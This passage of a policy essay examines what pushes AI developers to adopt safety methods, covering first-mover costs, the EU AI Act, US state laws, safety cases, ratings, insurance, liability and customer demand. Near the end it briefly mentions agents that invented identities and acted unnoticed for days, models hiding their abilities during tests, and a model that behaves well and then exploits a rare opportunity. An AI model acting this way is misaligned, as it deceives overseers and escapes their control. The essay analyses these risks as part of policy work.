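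Methods that fit into existing training, such as RLHF and data filtering, are cheap for large companies as well. Bengio and colleagues describe careful data curation as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. However, AISI reported in October 2026 that although filtering worked well on open protein models, further training could undo it.

Defaults may work less well on AI developers than on websites. Browser makers could decide for their users, but no one can do the same for OpenAI or Google, which write their own training software and choose their own defaults. These companies could still set defaults for the thousands of businesses that build products on their models, by supplying monitoring and restricted permissions unless a customer switches them off. This would spread precautions among users of AI but would not affect how the developers train models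 or use them internally.

### The disadvantage of going first

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a laboratory puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone adopts certain norms for reporting and checking safety research, such as publishing a plan before a study and letting outsiders try to refute the result. Following these norms takes time and staff, which slows the laboratory down in a market where speed brings funding, recruits and customers.

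Suppose a safety practice costs each of two rivals 2 units and brings each of them 3 in reputation and avoided accidents. If only one adopts it, 5 units of business move to the other. A rival that adopted alone would lose 4 units overall, so neither has reason to go first, even though each would gain 1 if both adopted.

| | Rival adopts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | company gains 1 | company loses 4 |
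| **Company refuses** | company gains 5 | company gains nothing |

The company does 4 units better by refusing to adopt, whatever its rival does. So both refuse, although they would be better off if both adopted. Navaie calls this a coordination failure, but with these numbers a promise to adopt together would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. Making the promise hold would take a penalty of more than 4 units. If less than 1 unit of business moved, each company would adopt without any penalty, so the argument depends on how many customers a careful company loses.

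Nobody has measured how much a developer loses by adopting a safeguard before its competitors do. Anthropic accepted extra computation for its weapons classifiers in 2025 and still has one of the strongest models on the market, which suggests that a developer can sometimes go first and stay competitive. But the classifiers inconvenience few customers, and a practice that delayed every release by months might hurt a developer more.

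Navaie proposes three ways to change the payoffs:

- **Conferences and journals** could refuse papers that make important safety claims without an independent check. Everyone who wants to publish there would then bear the same burden.
- **Funders** could reserve 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, which would spread the cost of checking.
- **Regulators and government buyers** could write the norms into codes of practice and purchasing rules, so that a laboratory that followed them could win contracts.

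The first of these would work better on universities than on the leading companies, which often publish safety research on their own websites. Paying for outside checks seems more promising, although the checkers would need access to the models. Navaie expects laws to come too slowly and would begin with publishers and funders.

Alignment research does seem to need more independent checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded it alone. Navaie also proposes norms but presents them as untested, so it isn't yet clear that adopting them would make any AI system safer.

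### What the laws require

A mandate can remove the disadvantage of going first if it binds every serious competitor. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a mandate. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must assess and reduce those risks, secure the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by attacking it. The Act does not name any alignment method, so each company chooses its own.

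These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is enough to matter to its managers.

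The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement by asking for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a later request to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

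The office may struggle to check the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This weakness resembles the one in the Republic of Srpska, where clinics ignored mandatory safety standards that nobody enforced, though the possible penalties for AI developers are much larger.

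American states have passed less demanding laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

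A company that breaks its own published plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes. Companies may promise little in response to the rule, since a vague plan is hard to break. The rule's main effect probably comes from disclosure, which gives journalists, customers and other regulators information to act on.

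Federal law may replace these state laws. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger text that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress has passed neither. The Senate version would do more to spread preventive methods than the state laws do, but an override with little in its place would do less.

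Governments could also require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. British nuclear regulators formally introduced them in 1965, and OpenAI has since named them as its goal. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the parts that matter. Aviation engineers build the argument from the first design decisions until the aircraft is retired, whereas AI safety cases have mostly tried to show that tests found nothing wrong with a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could become "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision someone has already made.

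In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly, had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with thirty years of service must be safe. Even in an industry that has used safety cases for decades, a mandate can lead people to write the document without taking the precautions it is meant to ensure.

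### Ratings, insurance and liability

Published indexes already grade AI companies on safety. The best known comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and also publishes Uuk's newsletter. Between the index's first edition in December 2024 and its third a year later, OpenAI's overall grade rose from D+ to C+ and Anthropic's from C to C+. In the second and third editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to control systems that match or exceed human capabilities.

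The grades may have encouraged some of the improvement, but the criteria also changed between editions. Unlike a crash test, the index largely grades policies and disclosures, which a company can improve without making a model safer. Car buyers may also pay more for a five-star rating because a safer car protects them, whereas an AI company's customers gain little from the company's plans for averting a catastrophe.

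Another index suggests that progress under a rating can reverse. Stanford researchers and their colleagues score AI developers out of 100 for transparency. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the criteria became tougher.

Insurers have so far done more to avoid AI risks than to reward precautions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude harm from generative AI. Several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. An exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so unlike Zachariah Allen's fire insurance for mill owners, it doesn't reward precautions. A few newer firms test AI agents against a safety standard before insuring them, but they mainly cover frequent failures, such as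 leaked data or false statements, for which they can soon collect a record of losses.

Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry it since 1957, although serious reactor accidents are very rare, and insurers inspect the plants. But a reactor's own policy covers only $500 million, a shared fund pays above that, and the law caps total liability. Insurers might inspect AI companies in the same way, but no private insurer could cover the worst cases.

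Making developers liable addresses the externality more directly, and liability already seems to influence how they handle harms to individual users. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the next month. A revised European directive will make producers liable for defective software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the producer was careless.

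A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than that. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safety method would halve that chance. The method would save society an average of $5 billion a year. A developer with $500 billion in assets can lose at most 5% of the damage, so the method would save it no more than $250 million a year. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 billion a year for the method, even though society would gain five times that. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the threat of a lawsuit would provide no incentive.

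A duty of care that regulators enforce before any harm occurs avoids this problem, which is a reason to care more about that part of the Senate draft than about damages. Its success would depend on how well regulators could recognise inadequate precautions, which they would have to judge using the same uncertain proxy measures.

### What customers already demand

All these remedies may be less necessary if customers want the methods anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are among the main obstacles to their use in business. A company that wants to sell an agent with access to a client's email and bank account has to show that the agent will not exceed its instructions or follow a stranger's. In the invented example of two rivals, customers would then move to the company that adopted the safety practice, and its rival would adopt it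 too.

Bengio and colleagues list substantial methods of this kind: confining agents to restricted environments, defending them against hidden instructions in the text they read, monitoring them as they work, stopping them mid-task, testing groups of agents together, and identifying agents so that people can trace what they did. Most of these would also help to contain a model that was deliberately working against its developer. The July agents invented identities and acted for days before anyone noticed. Restricted internet access, monitoring and traceable identities are the obvious precautions against both.

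Commercial demand is probably the strongest reason for developers to adopt alignment methods, as it was for RLHF. It should work best where failures are frequent enough for customers to notice. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in a thousand tasks will lose its maker business within weeks, but a model that behaves well for years and then exploits a rare opportunity would satisfy every customer until then. Customers also have little reason to pay for filtering weapons knowledge out of a model, checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests, or expensive ways of supervising systems that people can no longer judge.

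Customers also have little influence over work done before a sale. The Hugging Face break-in, the four incidents Anthropic found and UK AISI's July exercise all took place during testing. AISI highlights the risk from capable agents working in research settings with special access. Developers increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments, including safety experiments, and no customer sees how closely they supervise the models. But a company that has built a monitor for customers might also use it internally, as OpenAI now does, since the extra cost would be small.
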